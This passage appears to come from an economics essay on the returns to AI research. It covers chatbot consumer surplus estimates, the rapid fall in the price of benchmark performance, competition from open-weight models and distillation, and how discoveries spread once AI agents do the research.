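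The average came to $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with forecast worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. On those figures, companies would receive at most 8 per cent of surplus and revenue combined. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in general kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations.

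A small group of users accounts for much of the surplus. About 12 per cent of respondents said they would not give up access for $500. If each of them valued it at exactly $500, they would contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. The median user wanted about $11. If everyone valued access at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, close to the revenue figure. The average is the right basis for a total, but it depends heavily on hypothetical answers from people who may not turn down $500 in practice. It could also be too low, because the calculation ignores any value above $500.

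The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, although nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's revenue alone at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026, and attribute its growth to coding and other work by AI agents. A full comparison would include revenue from businesses and what those businesses gain from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies' revenue is probably a small share of the value they create. However, in the survey of executives that Princeton summarised, AI had so far done little for companies' productivity.

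The survey compares having AI chatbots with having none, so even an accurate total would not show what users gain from one more discovery. If one company's chatbot disappeared, most of its users could switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between people who used different chatbots, which suggests that many users regard them as close substitutes. One lab's latest improvement may therefore add little to the $172 billion, particularly if a rival is about to offer something similar.

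Changes in the surplus over time come closer to measuring the effect of new research. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the surplus rose by $56 billion. The higher average value per user would account for about $31 billion of that if the number of users had stayed the same, and the additional users would account for about $19 billion if the average value had stayed the same. The rest comes from the two increases combined. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, but all of the growth after March came from additional users. The average value per user fell slightly, although labs released several stronger models over that period.

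New users may value AI less than existing ones do, which would lower the average even if nobody's opinion had changed. A small fall could also be due to chance. But the result is also consistent with recent progress having mainly helped with specialised work, such as programming and mathematics, that most consumers don't do. If so, faster AI research would bring consumers less than the total suggests, at least for now.

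### Falling prices

Users also gain when AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of getting 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

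The rate at which prices fall varies with the test, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

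Lower prices can come from cheaper chips, better algorithms or smaller profit margins, and each implies something different about the return to AI research. Suppose it costs a lab 10 cents to answer a question and it charges 15. The lab discovers a method that halves the cost, a rival copies it, and competition pushes the price down to 6 cents. Users save 9 cents a question, but 4 of those cents were previously the lab's profit. On the questions people were already asking, society gains only the 5 cents by which the cost fell. The lab is worse off because its margin falls from 5 cents to 1.

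In this example the rival makes little from its copy because it also has to sell at 6 cents. Competition has passed most of the benefit on to users. An estimate of the social return would count the same gain twice if it added the rival's full cost saving to what users save from lower prices.

A rough calculation suggests that better algorithms explain less than half of the fall in price. In one estimate that Tadepalli uses, the compute needed to answer science questions at a fixed level of performance falls about 3.2-fold a year. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the remaining fourfold reduction must come from cheaper computing, smaller margins or other savings. The two figures come from different sets of models, so the true split could be quite different. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors cover large losses at AI companies. Some of the low prices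 may therefore be a temporary subsidy from investors to users.

A 13-fold fall in price also doesn't mean that users gain 13-fold. Someone who spends $20 a month on AI and wants nothing more from it can save at most $20 a month, however far the price falls. Users gain more only if lower prices make new uses worthwhile, and the price of answering exam questions may be a poor guide to what those uses would cost. A long project, for example, also needs repeated attempts, checks and human supervision, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

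Much of what users gain is an ordinary market benefit, like the value people get from a pair of shoes beyond its price. This benefit widens the gap between social and private returns, but it isn't a knowledge spillover and doesn't require AI to improve AI. Coarser evidence in Roodman and Bye's article suggests that prices have fallen at about the same rate since November 2021, well before AI could do much AI research. The feedback loop may be speeding up the fall now, but the average rate doesn't show it.

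Lower prices also affect how much rivals can take from the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues report that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If such models remain good enough at a fraction of the price, leading labs could lose much of their profit. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, replies that the leading labs are also rapidly cutting the cost of any given level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat. Users benefit in either case, but a lab that has to keep cutting its prices earns less from each discovery.

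### When AI makes the discoveries

Most of the evidence on how knowledge spreads predates AI's large role in research. Wang and colleagues use job records through 2023, and Mertens and colleagues study models through March 2025. Neither study separates discoveries made by AI from those made by people, so neither can show which leak more.

Capable AI should make discoveries easier to copy. A rival that hears a rough description of a new method can have agents write the code and try hundreds of variations until one works. In METR's estimates from the NanoGPT contest, improvements that contributors had copied or adapted already took about an eighth as much work as original ones. Rivals don't need the leader's agents for this, because open-weight models can now do much of the coding, and nobody can withdraw those models from a rival that has downloaded them.

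Falling prices also help rivals that copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its replies. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold in a year, a set of replies that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 a year later. By then the leader will probably have a better model, so the lower price helps a rival that is content to stay a year behind much more than one that wants to catch up.

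But labs can hide discoveries more easily when they keep their strongest models to themselves, as Anthropic did when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't access, and users can't benefit from it directly, although the lab's own researchers can. The measured lag of open-weight models then understates how far ahead the leader is. If a lab uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the released version is six months behind the one speeding up the lab's research.

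Less knowledge may also spread through workers changing jobs. Wang and colleagues found that workers brought the most benefit when they came from companies that experimented a lot. If agents run the experiments, engineers may learn less from them and have less to offer a new employer. But agents leave detailed records of what they tried and what failed, and a leak of those records could give a rival far more information than one engineer could remember.

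Greater secrecy wouldn't necessarily reduce the benefit to rivals, because cheap AI also strengthens their own feedback loops. In the two-lab example, a rival with a loop gain of 0.3 gets 0.41 times as much from a discovery as the lab that made it. If secrecy cut the leakage share from 30 to 20 per cent while better open-weight models raised the rival's loop gain to 0.6, the rival would get 0.47 times as much. Less leakage or a smaller improvement in the rival's loop would lower that figure.
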